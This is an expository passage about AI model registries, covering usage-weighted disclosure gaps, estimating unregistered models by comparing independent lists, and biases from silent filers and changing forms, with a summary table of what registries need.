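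Counting models is also a poor guide to how much missing information matters, because people use some models far more than others. Luccioni and colleagues looked at the 20 most-used language models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the tokens. Another 14% went through models whose developers had released enough, such as the weights or compute data, for outsiders to estimate their environmental impact, and 2% went through a model with directly disclosed figures. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, and the figures are more than a year old. A registry with deployment records could publish the share of use covered by complete entries, as well as the share of models.

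### Models that nobody has filed

The calculations for the 40 models depend on knowing that there are 40. A registry's operators can count the gaps in its entries, but they need an outside list to count the developers that never filed one.

Comparing registries can reveal possible gaps in them, as it did for American data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* combined five registries from four states in April 2025 and identified 750 groups of companies. Of these, 291 had not registered in California and 524 had not registered in Texas. The organisation sent its findings to the state authorities but warned that they did not prove any violations, because the states' definitions differ and some companies may have left the business. The comparison also could not find brokers that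 had registered nowhere, which may be the worst offenders.

Registers of AI systems used by governments are no closer to complete. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers and Inventories* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared national registers with international collections covering the same countries. The Dutch national register had 1,507 records and an international collection had 168 for the Netherlands, but Das and Guha could confirm only 9 matches. In Norway, 48 of the 65 systems in the international collection were also in the national register. Some of the low overlap comes from different names and definitions, and Das and Guha probably missed some matches. Even so, neither Dutch list can be treated as complete.

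An analyst can estimate how many models a law covers by comparing the registry with a second, independently compiled list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose a registry has 40 models, and a journalist independently lists 30 that the law seems to cover, 24 of which are in the registry. The registry then appears to hold 80% of covered models (24 of 30), which suggests a total of 40 / 0.8 = 50. The method assumes that a model's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Models from secretive developers are likely to be missing from both, so 50 is probably too low.

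If there are 10 unregistered models, the conclusions about safety weaken too. There are still 24 known passes after the inspections, but now 15 of 50 models are in doubt, so the pass rate is between 48% and 78% instead of between 60% and 72.5%.

For AI, the outside lists could include Epoch AI's database, the model catalogues of online services and the registers of other jurisdictions. Cloud companies' records could reveal large training runs whose developers never announced a model. A model that a company trains on its own chips and uses only internally may be on none of these lists, and officials would probably find out about it only from an employee or an inspection.

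### What each question requires

Trends are hard to read from a registry because the set of developers that file can change. Suppose three developers use 1, 2 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP for their largest models in one year, and all declare it. The average is 3 × 10^26. The next year each developer doubles its compute, but the one using the most withholds its figure. The average of the two declarations, 2 and 4 × 10^26, is again 3 × 10^26, so compute appears not to have grown.

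Changes to the form can have a similar effect. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) reports that the questions in the US government's inventories of its own AI uses changed between releases, and that the lack of permanent identifiers makes it hard to follow a system over time. Das and Guha also distinguish fields a register never requested from fields a filer left blank. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 topics they compared, and filers complete about 55% of its fields on average. Argentina's covers five and has no blanks. A ranking by completeness would put Argentina first, although the average American entry contains about twice as many answers.

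The table sets out what a registry needs to contain before it can answer four common questions.

| Question | What the registry must contain | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many covered models exist? | An entry for every filed model, with a permanent identifier, and an outside list to compare with | Models on neither list, such as those a company uses only internally |
| Has a particular model been tested? | A compulsory answer on whether the developer ran the test, a record naming the exact version, and plans filed before testing | Tests that the developer ran without registering them |
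| Is the model safe? | Independent tests of the released version, with and without safeguards, a level of concern set in advance, and reports of later incidents | Dangers that nobody tested for; the most the records can support is that the model passed certain tests |
| Is training compute rising? | Declarations for the same group of developers each year, under the same counting rules, with estimates kept separate and silent developers listed | The compute of developers that stay silent, within whatever range outside evidence allows |
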